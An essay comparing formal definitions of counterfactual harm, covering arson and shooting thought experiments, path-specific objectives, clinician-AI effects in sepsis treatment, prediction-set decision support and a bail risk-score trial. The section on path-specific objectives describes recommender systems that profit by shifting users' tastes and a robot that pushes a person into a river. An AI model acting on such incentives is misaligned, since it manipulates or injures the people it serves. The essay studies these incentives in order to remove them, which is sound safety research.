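The reply is consistent and applies equally well to the shop, which harmed the owner whether or not anyone should blame it. But Beckers and colleagues begin their article by citing the need for a legal and regulatory framework for autonomous systems that harm people. A regulator could not use this notion of harm alone to decide which conduct to forbid, because the shop and the arsonist get the same score.

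Measuring harm against a default action also gives an awkward result here. Richens and colleagues say that if Alice were a clerk in a golf shop and Bob had already paid, her default would be to hand the clubs over. If she fails to do so and Eve robs him, Alice's harm is 1 − 0 = 1, while Eve's, measured against not robbing him, is 0.8, so the clerk who forgot an order has done more harm than the robber. Alice's duty to supply golf clubs had nothing to do with protecting anyone from robbery, but once the default makes her act harmful, everything that follows from it counts towards her harm, including Eve's free choice to rob Bob.

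### The drowning soldier

In another counterexample, a soldier is drowning, and his officer should rescue him if possible. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and a second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

Richens and colleagues write R for the rescue attempt, S₁ and S₂ for the two shots and D for the death. The equations are S₁ = R, S₂ = not R, and D is false only if R is true and both shots are false. In the actual case, R and S₁ are false. If we hold S₁ at false and make R true, S₂ becomes false and the soldier lives. So the officer's failure to act is an actual cause of the death, and it harmed the soldier if d is above his utility when dead. But the soldier would have died whatever the officer did, so with rescue as the default action, the harm done by the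 officer is 0.

They suggest that strict harm does not involve holding anything fixed in this way, but H3 does not exclude this case. The soldier also dies if the officer attempts the rescue, and H3 allows ties, so this is strict harm too.

The example supports their definition less than it seems to. They say that the second sharpshooter clearly harmed the soldier. But in their equations the soldier dies unless someone rescues him, so he would have drowned if the sharpshooter had not fired. Measured against not shooting, then, the sharpshooter did no harm, and he is not an actual cause of the death in this model either. Adding separate variables for drowning and for death by shooting makes him a cause, because we can then hold fixed that the soldier did not drown. The officer, however, also remains a cause.

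Beckers and colleagues treat the problem as one about causation in general. In their simpler version, an officer decides whether to order two soldiers to shoot someone. One soldier is a spy who will do the opposite of whatever the officer orders, so the victim dies either way. It sounds right to say that the officer caused the death if he gives the order, but much less plausible if he doesn't, although the structure is the same. They mention that a norm against ordering a shooting could separate the two cases, without developing the idea. It is fair to leave that to work on causation, but until someone supplies the norm, their definition of harm carries over the same judgment about whether the officer caused the death.

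### When a second agent puts things right

A second agent can also undo the damage. Richens et al. describe a thief who hacks the credit card of a man with only $1 and takes K dollars from him. A colleague then takes pity on the man and gives him K dollars. If the default is that he has his $1, H1 fails, so by this definition the theft did not harm him. To get a harm of K from the formula, we would have to set the default at 1 + K or more, which would mean that the more the thief stole, the more money the man was entitled to expect.

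Their basic formula also gives 0, since he would have had the same dollar without the theft. They count the theft as harmful by excluding the colleague's response from the comparison. Beckers and colleagues reply that the theft seems harmful regardless of the repayment only if "harmful" is used in a moral sense, close to "blameworthy". Their reply would also imply that an arsonist does not harm a building's owner if a charity rebuilds the building so well that the owner loses nothing.

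### The car that did not warn its driver

In the last example, the second agent never gets to act. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car. It could alert the driver, but the manufacturer assumes drivers need 10 seconds to react. Instead, the car steers into the safety fence, which injures the driver much less severely than hitting the stationary car would have.

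Let the driver's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car, and let the default d be 1. In the manufacturer's model, the car can only do nothing or steer into the fence. If we hold fixed that it did not hit the stationary car, then without the swerve the driver would have been unhurt, so H1 and H2 hold and the swerve harmed him. But if the car had actually done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car and his utility would have been 0. H3 therefore fails, so this is not strict harm, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

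The driver says he would have steered around the stationary car if warned, so we add "alert the driver" as a third possible act. If he is right, his utility after an alert would have been 1, so H3 holds for that alternative and the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues say their definition shows exactly what the two sides disagree about, but they do not try to settle which model is right.

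The amount of harm is the same in both models, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Beckers and colleagues' *Quantifying Harm* leaves H3 out of this calculation on the ground that H3 rarely matters, but in this case the manufacturer and the driver are arguing only about H3.

The answer changes more sharply when harm is measured against a default action. Compared with doing nothing, the swerve did no harm and brought a benefit of 0.5. Compared with alerting the driver, it did a harm of 0.5 if he would have avoided the crash. If he had only a 30% chance of avoiding it, and would otherwise have hit the stationary car, the expected harm is 0.15 and the expected benefit 0.35. The car's score therefore depends on what the driver would have decided if warned, even though he never made that decision.

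### Who chooses the default?

Each side accuses the other of leaving too much to the modeller. The 2022 conference version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm* objects that, under Richens and colleagues' definition, an agent who performs the default action can never do harm. For example, a doctor prescribes a drug and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. The doctor plainly harmed the patient, but if prescribing the drug is the default, the definition gives a harm of 0.

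Richens and colleagues answer that when an act is its own default, it is harmless only compared with itself, which is trivial. The default is a baseline for comparison, like the control group in a drug trial, and need not be the right thing to do. Someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient usually means compared with no drug, and by that comparison the harm is positive. On this view, the question "Did the shop harm the owner?" is incomplete until we say what we are comparing the sale with.

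But when they explain why Alice's default is to keep her clubs, they appeal to her lack of any ethical obligation to give them away. So the default does depend on a norm in the case where it matters most. Beckers and colleagues argue in 2024 that the notion has little purpose if any act can serve as the default, and that if only some can, we need to know which. A shop's lawyer will choose selling as the default and the owner's lawyer will choose refusing to sell, so each will get the answer they want from the definition.

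A default utility is open to a similar complaint, since Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing it and regard reasonable disagreement about it as a feature. But it gives the shop's lawyer less room to argue, because a default that clears the shop also clears the arsonist.

The other main dispute is over which alternatives count. Richens and colleagues start with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% survive. Compared with no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, but Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because it kills them when they would have recovered untreated.

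Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with all the other options and take being cured as the default. Treatment 2 then harms the 20% whom it kills. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% die under it and Treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of them if the two treatments' effects are independent. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. This is a good objection to that default but not to Richens and colleagues' definition. They take Treatment 1 as the default when clinical guidelines require it, so a doctor who withholds it in that case does harm.

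If an act is compared with every alternative, a bystander to a crime can count as harming the victim. Suppose a passer-by sees the arsonist at work and could easily stop him, but walks on. With a default utility of 1, the passer-by caused a fire rather than no fire and harmed the owner by 1, as much as the arsonist did. Richens and colleagues consider a bystander with no duty of care who leaves a patient untreated. They make doing nothing the default, so the harm is 0, but add that the failure to help may still be morally reprehensible.

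## Counting only some causal routes: harm that excludes other agents' decisions

A default utility that clears the shop also clears the arsonist, and a default action clears the shop only because shops normally sell petrol. Neither result depends on the buyer's choice to start the fire. But the appendices to *Counterfactual Harm* also let a modeller count an act's effects along some causal routes and ignore its effects along others, which can clear the first agent because the harm passed through a second agent's decision.

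### Leaving out a route

*Path-specific harm* needs a causal model, a utility function and a default action, like the basic formula, and also a choice of routes. We calculate it in four steps:

1. Draw an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation mentions it, and decide which arrows to exclude.
2. Use what actually happened to work out the outside factors.
3. Replace the act with the default action and solve the equations again. Across an excluded arrow, a variable still receives the actual value of its cause. Across every other arrow, it receives the new value.
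4. Subtract the victim's actual utility from the utility in the recalculated world. If the answer is negative, the harm is 0.

If we are unsure of the outside factors, we average the result over the possibilities. In the simplest graphs, the act affects the outcome both through an arrow straight to it and through one intermediate variable. Richens and colleagues call harm by the first route *direct harm*, harm by the second *indirect harm*, and harm by all routes *total harm*.

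They say that people usually exclude a causal route because they don't regard some outcomes as natural consequences of the act. To measure how harmful an act such as robbery is in itself, they exclude every route that passes through another agent's actions. This exclusion comes closer to Hart and Honoré's rule than any other part of the definitions of harm.

Halpern's definition of actual cause also allows variables to be held at their actual values but doesn't require it, so a but-for cause is still a cause. In this measure of harm, the modeller chooses which routes to exclude, and effects along those routes never count. An act can therefore have a harm of 0 even if there would have been no fire without it.

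### The petrol cases

Richens and colleagues do not discuss the petrol cases, so the results below come from applying their definition. The owner's utility is again 1 if the building stands and 0 if it burns. The default actions are to refuse the sale, not to pay, and to take care.

In the seller case (S = U, B = S × D, Y = B), we exclude the arrow from S to B because B is the buyer's act. Setting S to 0 then leaves B at 1, since B still receives the actual value S = 1. The building still burns, so the shop's direct harm is 0. If we count all routes, B becomes 0 and the building stands, so the total harm is 1.

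The equations are the same for the person who hired the arsonist, so his direct harm is also 0 and his total harm is 1. Counting only direct harm clears the shop, as Hart and Honoré would, but it also clears him.

Anne's case is different because the fire can't start without the petrol she spills. In Halpern and Hitchcock's model, F = min(AS, BT), so the spill has an arrow to the fire as well as one to Bob's throw. To calculate Anne's direct harm, we exclude the arrow to Bob's throw and suppose she had been careful. Bob still throws his cigarette, but there is no fire because there is no petrol on the ground. Her direct harm is 1, whether Bob was careless or malicious.

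| First agent | Total harm | Direct harm |
|---|---|---|
| shop, with the arson as a single step | 1 | 0 |
| hirer | 1 | 0 |
| Anne, with careless Bob | 1 | 1 |
| Anne, with malicious Bob | 1 | 1 |

We have now broken a causal chain at a second agent, but not where the lawyers in Anne's case would break it. They hold that Bob's act clears Anne when he is malicious, but her direct harm in that case is still 1.

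The shop's score of 0 also depends on how we choose the variables. The variable B stands for "the buyer sets the fire", which combines the petrol and the match. Suppose we instead let I = 1 if the buyer strikes a match at the building, and write I = S × D and Y = min(S, I), so that the fire needs both petrol and ignition. This model gives the same predictions about selling and refusing. But if we exclude the arrow from S to I and set S to 0, the buyer strikes his match without any petrol and the building doesn't burn, so the shop's direct harm is 1.

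The shop's lawyer could reply that the petrol reached the building only because the buyer carried it there. If we add a variable for carrying, every route from the sale to the fire passes through something the buyer did, and the shop's direct harm is 0 again. The owner's lawyer cannot restore the hirer's direct harm in a similar way, because a fire does not need money as it needs petrol. Depending on how we draw the graph, the lawful shop may do more direct harm than the hirer.

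Excluding only routes through the second agent's decisions, but not his actions, makes this worse. If the buyer had made up his mind before he entered the shop, the sale did not affect his decision, so no route is excluded and the shop's direct harm is 1. The hired man decided because of the money, so the hirer's only route goes through a decision and the hirer's direct harm is 0.

The restriction also ignores whether the second agent acted freely. Suppose the hirer threatens to kill a man unless he burns the building. With S = 1 for the threat, the equations are unchanged and the hirer's direct harm is 0, although Hart and Honoré would say that a coerced act does not break the chain of causation. If the hirer sets a timer instead, there is no agent's act to exclude and his direct harm is 1. The result therefore depends on whether B is an agent's act, which the modeller has to know before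 choosing the routes. To exclude only free, deliberate and informed acts, the modeller would have to add the legal rule by hand, as with the override discussed earlier.

### A forestalled robbery, a mercy shooting and a repaid theft

In the examples Richens and colleagues use to introduce the method, excluding routes often instead increases an agent's harm.

In one example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Eve robs Bob only if Alice doesn't. If the default is that Alice leaves Bob alone, her total harm is 0, because Eve would have taken the clubs. If we exclude Alice's effect on Eve, Eve still does nothing in the recalculated world, Bob keeps his clubs, and Alice's direct harm is 1. Excluding another agent's response can therefore add harm, as it does for Alice, or remove it, as it does for the person who hired the arsonist.

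Both effects appear when a competitor next door is also willing to sell the petrol. With refusal as the default, the shop's total harm is 0 because the buyer would have gone to the competitor. If we exclude only the effect of a refusal on whether he goes next door, a refusal leaves him without petrol and the shop's harm is 1. If we also exclude the effect of the sale on the arson, he burns the building anyway and the harm is 0 again.

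Richens and colleagues also give two stories with the same causal graph, both based on a problem raised by Carlson, Johansson and Risberg:

- **The robbery.** Bob has $2. Alice, a thief, sees that a more effective thief, Eve, is following him too, and steals $1 before Eve can act. Eve would have taken both dollars but cannot rob someone who has just been robbed.
- **The mercy shooting.** Eve has captured Bob and intends to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, but she can shoot Bob, who dies painlessly.

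Bob's utility is 2 if nobody touches him, 1 if Alice acts and 0 if Eve acts. Alice's total harm is 0 in both stories, because if she had not acted, Eve would have, leaving Bob with 0 instead of 1. Her direct harm is 1 in both, because if she had not acted and Eve's inaction were held fixed, Bob would have had 2.

Intuitively, Alice harms Bob when she robs him but not when she shoots him, so Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the robbery and total harm for the shooting. They add that shooting someone is still harmful in itself, so the question "Did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer. They also cite a 2007 study by Waldmann and Dieterich as evidence that people attribute harm more readily to its direct cause than to someone who brings it about as a side effect.

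Beckers and colleagues' definition gives both stories the same verdict if the default utility is 2 in each. Alice's act is harm in both, but it is not strict harm, because the alternative would have led to something worse. To reach different verdicts, a modeller would have to argue that a captive about to be tortured has a lower default utility than a man in a marketplace.

In the repaid theft, the victim starts with $1, the thief takes K dollars, and a colleague gives the victim the same amount, so the total harm is 0. To exclude the theft's effect on the colleague, we compare this outcome with a world where nobody steals but the colleague still pays K dollars. The victim would then have 1 + K dollars instead of $1, so the thief's direct harm is K. This comparison is odd, but the result is useful. Richens and colleagues point out that we may want to punish the thief and reward the colleague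 in proportion to what each did.

Treating all other agents' decisions the same way fails when we combine this case with the hirer's. Suppose a charity gives the owner cash equal to the value of the burned building. If we count every route, the harm done by the hirer is 0 because the owner has lost nothing. If we exclude every route through another agent, the harm is also 0 because the arsonist's act no longer counts. To get a harm of 1, we have to count the route through the arsonist's decision but exclude the one through the charity's.

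### Who chooses the routes?

Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues never explain how to choose which causal routes to count. By choosing suitable routes, Richens and colleagues can get the same results as Halpern's definition gets by holding variables fixed, at least in the preemption cases that both sides discuss. But the choice gives the modeller "a significant extra degree of freedom to tailor the results", and Beckers and colleagues want a more principled way to make it.

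Richens and colleagues reply that choosing which causal routes to count is part of specifying the question. Statisticians who measure a treatment's effect likewise have to state the comparison and, if they want only part of the effect, the routes they are counting, because the definition of a treatment effect doesn't specify either.

Their example is a badly designed drug trial in which the untreated patients receive extra care. Suppose the drug adds five months of life and the extra care adds three. The drug's total benefit is two months, because treated patients miss the extra care. Its direct benefit is five months. Both figures are correct, but someone who asks how good the drug is probably wants the direct benefit.

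Richens and colleagues also direct the complaint back at Beckers and colleagues' definition. In the case of the drowning soldier and the two sharpshooters, the officer's total harm is 0. The harm is 1 only if we exclude his effect on the first sharpshooter and count his effect on the second, and nobody has a reason to ask about that combination. Beckers and colleagues' definition still finds harm, because it accepts any set of fixed variables that produces harm. Richens and colleagues compare this to trying every set of routes and keeping the worst result.

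The reply is convincing for a researcher, who can publish both figures. But a court has to give one answer about whether the hirer harmed the owner, so it needs a reason to prefer one set of routes.

Richens and colleagues count the route through Eve in the shooting because Alice fired precisely to change what Eve would do. They do not turn this into a general rule, but one possible rule is to count a route through another agent only if the first agent acted in order to use it. The hirer pays to make the arsonist act, so we count that route and his harm is 1. An ordinary shop sells petrol for the money, so we exclude the buyer's act and the shop's harm is 0 (if we treat the arson as a single step). The thief did not steal to prompt a gift, and the hirer did not want the charity to pay, so we exclude both responses. In the forestalled robbery, Alice wanted the clubs and was not trying to protect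 Bob from Eve, so her harm is 1.

This rule gives the intuitive answer in all these cases, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention could make it precise. But it has a serious problem. Under this rule, a shopkeeper who knows his customer is an arsonist and sells to him only for the money does no harm, while the same sale does a harm of 1 if the shopkeeper has a grudge against the owner. Beckers and colleagues, who think that even a forest fire can harm people, would probably say that the rule measures something closer to blame. The rule also depends on the first agent's aims, so the second agent's freedom still doesn't affect the result.

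### Building the choice into a machine's objective

The choice of routes has practical consequences if we design a system to avoid harm. Richens and colleagues propose that such a system should maximize a *harm-penalised utility*:

V = U − λh

Here U is the ordinary utility, h is the harm, and λ is the system's aversion to harm. If λ is 0, the system treats harm like any other loss of utility. If λ is positive, it accepts an extra unit of harm only if benefit rises by more than 1 + λ units.

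In one example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. An assistant that maximizes her expected return multiplies by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. One that penalizes variance never chooses the $10, and shrinks or cancels the investment instead. A harm-averse assistant, with leaving the investment alone as the default, takes the $10 once λ is above about 11.9.

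They also applied the method to trial data on the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, using not giving the drug as the default. Raising λ from 0 to 100 reduced the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. A lower dose could reduce the expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the drug's effect.

Richens and colleagues suggest that λ could differ between routes, with a high aversion to direct harm and a lower aversion to harm through other agents. For example, suppose an automated petrol pump assigns a value of 2 to a sale and −3 to a fire. With the earlier rates, selling to an ordinary customer raises the chance of a fire from 0.01 to 0.30. The sale is therefore worth 2 − 3 × 0.29 = 1.13 more than a refusal, and the expected harm to the owner is 0.87. If λ is 2 for all harm, the penalty of 1.74 exceeds 1.13 and the pump refuses. If λ is 0 for harm through other agents, it sells.

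Even then, the pump still takes fires into account, because they lower U. If a customer is known to be an arsonist who will start a fire with probability 0.90, selling is worth 2 − 3 × 0.89 = −0.67 compared with refusing, so the pump refuses whatever λ is.

### Objectives that ignore what people do

A more drastic proposal removes the effects along some causal routes from the objective. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) consider systems that recommend content, which can do well by making users' tastes more predictable instead of serving the tastes they have. It is hard to write a reward for the "right" tastes, so the three try to remove the system's incentive to change what users like.

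In this approach, a part of the world is *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate actions can easily damage it. People's political beliefs might be an example. The system maximizes only the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part. To calculate these effects, the designer assumes that the delicate part develops as it would have under a default action.

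This works because of the *instrumental control incentive*. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains that an agent has this incentive over a variable if being able to choose its influence on that variable separately from its other effects would matter to it. Without a causal route from the agent's decision through the variable to the agent's utility, that choice can't matter, so the agent has no reason to control the variable.

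Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its plans as if the person will still be on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility often desirable, though the objective gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the river.

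We can apply the same objective to the petrol cases by treating the second agent's act as the delicate part. Earlier, the hirer valued a fire at 20 and paid 5 for a 0.9 chance of one, so paying was worth 0.9 × 20 − 5 = 13. Under a path-specific objective, he must assume that the arsonist will act as if unpaid and start a fire with probability 0.01. Paying is then worth 0.01 × 20 − 5 = −4.8, and not paying is worth 0.2, so he does not pay.

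The same change makes the petrol pump dangerous. It must also assume that the known arsonist will start a fire with probability 0.01, whether or not he gets petrol. Selling is worth 2 − 0.03 = 1.97 and refusing is worth −0.03, so the pump sells, although it would have refused under its ordinary objective. Ignoring the route through the other person removes the hirer's incentive to use him, but it also removes the pump's incentive to take his likely actions into account.

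Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad. They say that stability is hard to prove and that earlier methods of the same kind relied on it implicitly. An arsonist who lacks only petrol is not stable in this sense.

Their experiment on recommendations shows the same problem. In the simulation, users become more interested in whatever topics the system shows them. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, and even recommending articles at random caused some. An accurate system keeps showing people what they already like, which changes their tastes even if the system gains nothing from the change.

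### How much of an effect passes through other agents?

We can measure how much other agents' responses contribute to the harm instead of deleting them. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) does this for a simulated patient with sepsis. At each step, an AI system recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician either accepts it or substitutes another. Suppose the patient dies, and a different recommendation would probably have saved him. That recommendation may have been a better treatment, or a bad one that the clinician would have replaced.

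The *clinician-specific effect* is the part of the AI's effect on the patient that passes through the clinician. We define it using three worlds. In the first, the AI makes the different recommendation and we record what the clinician does from then on. The second is what actually happened. In the third, the AI does everything it actually did, but the clinician acts as in the first world. The effect is the difference in the patient's chances between the third world and the second.

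An ordinary path-specific effect uses only two worlds, and Triantafyllou and colleagues show that it can give the wrong answer here. Suppose the clinician ignores the AI's recommendations and takes over only when the patient becomes critical. A different recommendation could still change what the clinician does later, by changing the patient's condition. One version of the path-specific effect excludes that route and is always 0. Another includes it, but can be nonzero even for a clinician who never overrides the AI.

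The study simulated treatments that failed and selected 9,197 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. The average clinician-specific effect fell as the clinician's trust in the AI rose, and reached 0 when the clinician always accepted its advice. Even with trust at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75, which means that much of the apparent effect of a better recommendation came from the clinician responding differently.

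These estimates rest on an assumption about how chance affects each variable, which the data cannot confirm. In a separate game with six agents, where Triantafyllou and colleagues knew the true model, a wrong assumption could cause large errors. The sepsis results changed little when they tried five other versions of the assumption.

When we apply the three worlds to the petrol cases, we find that the whole effect of the hirer's payment passes through the arsonist. In Halpern and Hitchcock's model, none of the effect of Anne's spill passes through Bob, because he throws his cigarette whether or not there is petrol on the ground. A malicious Bob who threw it only because he saw the petrol would be like the buyer in the model where the fire needs both petrol and a match. In that model, refusing the sale prevents the fire if the buyer's response stays fixed, and the buyer's changed response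 prevents it if the sale stays fixed. Each of these effects is 1, but the total effect is also 1, so the two do not sum to the total.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by making the changes in order. It first changes all the later agents' responses and records the effect. It then adds the change in the act itself and attributes the rest of the total effect to how the environment develops. The two parts always add up to the total, but the order can change how the total is divided. In the shop's case, this order gives all the credit for preventing the fire to the buyer's response, while the reverse order would give it all to the refusal.

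The Shapley value divides the agents' part between individuals, which matters because separate agent-specific effects can be a poor guide to their combined effect. Across 8,728 alternative actions in the sepsis simulation, the clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95%.

An agent who only gives instructions can get no share of the effect under this division. In another experiment, a language model plans deliveries for two robots, and the researchers force one robot to pick up a green object instead of a pink one. The planner responds by telling that robot to deliver the object to the green location. The planner's share of the effect is 0 because its instructions change nothing unless a robot acts on them, and the whole effect is assigned to the robot that moves. A hirer's direct harm is 0 for much the same reason.

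Triantafyllou and colleagues also suggest using the division to assign blame. In one simulated case, the patient's treatment failed, but it would have succeeded with probability 0.82 if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. About 45.6% of the override's effect passes through what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards, and 54.4% through the patient's condition. If the clinician could not have been expected to predict the AI's later responses, perhaps because this version of the AI was new, Triantafyllou and colleagues would leave out the AI's share and assign the clinician 73.5% of the blame.

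This reduces the earlier agent's share because the later agent was unpredictable, so it would apply equally if the later agent were an AI with no free will. The same reduction could apply to a shop that could not have known what its customer would do, but not to the hirer, who paid the arsonist expecting him to set the fire.

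## Measuring an algorithm's harm when a human makes the final decision

The sepsis researchers could replay a simulated patient's treatment with different advice and see how the clinician would respond, but nobody can replay a real decision. To measure the harm an advisory system does, researchers must therefore infer what the human would have decided without it. They have tried this with volunteers who label pictures and with a judge who sets bail. In both cases the system is the first agent and the human is the intervening agent.

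### Choosing from a shortlist

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study systems that give an expert a shortlist of possible answers. Such a system does counterfactual harm, relative to a default of working alone, if an expert who would have been right without the shortlist gets the answer wrong with it.

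To make the shortlist, a classifier gives each label a score between 0 and 1. The list contains the label with the top score and every other label that scores at least 1 − λ, so a higher λ gives a longer list. At λ = 1 it contains every label, which amounts to leaving the expert alone. The causal model has four equations:

- X = f₁(V), the picture
- Y = f₂(V), its correct label
- C = f₃(λ, X), the shortlist
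- Ŷ = f₄(U, V, C), the expert's answer

V stands for whatever produces the picture and its label, and U for the expert's individual characteristics. To find the harm, we take a case where the expert answered correctly on their own, keep U and V consistent with what happened, lower λ, and compute the probability that the expert's answer would be wrong. If the expert answered incorrectly on their own, the harm is 0. The expert's answer is an ordinary variable in this model, as the buyer's act was in the seller case.

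To apply Richens and colleagues' definition, one would start from what an expert did with the system and work out what the same expert would have done alone. Straitouri and colleagues start from experts working alone, so they can estimate the harm before anyone uses the system.

The experts in this study have to choose a label from the system's list, so they can't ignore the system. If the list omits the right label, they will be wrong. Even when the list includes it, an expert who would have been right without the system might choose the wrong label, and we need an assumption to say how often that happens.

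The stronger assumption is *counterfactual monotonicity*, which means that removing wrong labels from a list never turns an expert's right answer into a wrong one. Under this assumption, the average harm is the fraction of cases in which the expert was right alone and the list omits the right label. Researchers can count these cases from records of experts working alone. But no experiment can check the assumption, because that would require the same expert's answers to the same picture with two different lists and everything else unchanged.

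This assumption also means that the expert's judgement never adds to the harm. Every harmful error occurs because the system left the expert no right answer to choose, so even Hart and Honoré would have little reason to say that the expert's choice breaks the causal chain between the system and the harm.

The weaker assumption, *interventional monotonicity*, is that for any given picture, experts are right at least as often with a shorter list as with a longer one, provided that both contain the right label. An experiment can check this assumption, but the assumption gives only bounds on the harm. The lower bound is the same fraction as before. The upper bound adds the cases where the expert was wrong alone and the list includes the right label. It holds because any harmed experts not counted in the lower bound err on pictures whose list includes the right label, and errors on those pictures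 are no more common with the list than without it.

Suppose experts working alone label 770 of 1,000 pictures correctly. The list omits the right label for 20 of those 770 and for 30 of the 230 they got wrong. The harm is 2% under the stronger assumption. Under the weaker one, it is between 2% and 22%, because the lists include the right label for 200 of the pictures the experts got wrong alone. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between their bounds is often large.

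### Keeping harm under a limit

To keep average harm within a chosen limit α, the designer collects n pictures with their correct labels and the answers of experts working alone. For each λ, let k be the number of pictures that the expert labeled correctly but whose list would omit the correct label. Under counterfactual monotonicity, the designer can accept any λ for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With 999 pictures and a limit of 1%, k can be at most 9. Longer lists never increase k, so any value of λ above an acceptable one is also acceptable. The guarantee holds on average over random samples of pictures.

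Under the weaker assumption, the designer must also limit the cases where the expert was wrong when deciding alone and the list includes the right label. Longer lists produce more of these cases, so λ now has an upper limit as well as a lower one, and there may be no value that satisfies both.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on noisy photographs with 16 possible labels. One dataset had 32,431 answers from 145 people working alone, so they used a statistical model to predict how accurate people would be when choosing from lists of labels. The other had 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who did use lists. The method usually kept harm below the limit and was often stricter than necessary. But every system that could shorten the list did some harm, and the most accurate systems exceeded a limit of 1%. Removing wrong labels helps people who would have chosen one of them, but the systems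 sometimes remove the right label too.

These results come from one collection of pictures, with all mistakes counted as equally bad. The harm figures in the main experiments also depend on the assumption of counterfactual monotonicity. The finding that shortlists do some harm does not, since nobody can choose a label missing from the list.

### When the system has the last word, and when people adapt

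In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), the expert first proposes a list of labels, and an AI system then removes some and adds others to produce the final list. The system causes harm when it drops a right answer the expert had included. In the example above, dropping 20 of the expert's 770 right answers would be a harm of 2.6%, because Noorani and colleagues divide by the cases the expert had right instead of by all cases. The measure is otherwise the same as for the shortlists, even though no human makes a decision after the system does.

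Experts may also change how they work once they know the system, for example by proposing longer or shorter lists for cases they have learned it handles well. Noorani and colleagues therefore have a version that adjusts its thresholds after each case. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) deals with a system that intervenes several times in one case. The system's lists affect what the human does next, so the designer can't set the thresholds in advance from old records.

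Even accurate advice can lead to worse decisions if people respond by checking less. In a model from *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), a decision maker can pay for diagnostic information before choosing a treatment. The patient's condition has three possible states, and the AI's advice identifies the severe one perfectly. The decision maker stops gathering information when they have the advice, whatever the advice is. The value of the resulting decisions falls by about 17.6%, although the decision maker is better off overall because they avoid the cost of information. If a doctor saves that cost and the patient bears the worse decision, the advice makes patients worse off on average, entirely because the doctor chooses to stop testing.

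### A risk score the judge may ignore

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) studies a case in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the intervening agent is a judge who is free to ignore the algorithm. When someone first appears in court after an arrest, the judge decides whether to release them on a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return, or to require cash bail. The algorithm, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses the person's age and criminal record to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

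Court staff calculated the scores in every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge could follow the recommendation, modify it or ignore it. The table gives the results for 1,891 people, calculated from Imai and colleagues' counts.

| | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| smaller cash bail (about $1,000 or less) | 14.0% | 13.7% |
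| larger cash bail | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| new violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Imai and colleagues assume that the score can affect what an arrested person does only through the judge's decision. This is plausible because the person probably doesn't know whether the judge has seen the score. The chain from score to decision to crime then has the same structure as the chain from sale to arson to fire, with the judge as the intervening agent.

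A further assumption is that detaining people never makes them more likely to offend, which leaves three kinds of case. In safe cases the person would not offend even if released, in preventable cases they would offend only if released, and in risky cases they would offend either way. A useful score should make the judge stricter in preventable cases and more lenient in safe ones.

The trial can show the direction of these effects. For example, if new crimes become more common when the judge has the score, the judge must be releasing more people whose crimes were preventable. To estimate the size of the effects, Imai and colleagues had to assume that their data included everything relevant that the judge knew. This assumption is doubtful because lawyers sometimes told the judge about a person's job or family. The researchers therefore tested how far an unrecorded factor could change the results,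 and the results mostly held.

Imai and colleagues found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions in any kind of case. They saw some signs that it made the judge more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with higher-risk men, but stress that these results are preliminary.

### Counting unnecessary bail

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) use a slightly updated version of the same data to ask how often the judge makes a mistake. They define a mistake by what the arrested person would do if released on a signature bond. The judge may release someone who then commits a crime, or require cash bail from someone who would not have committed one. We can't identify individual mistakes of the second kind from the trial, because nobody knows how a person who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature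 bond.

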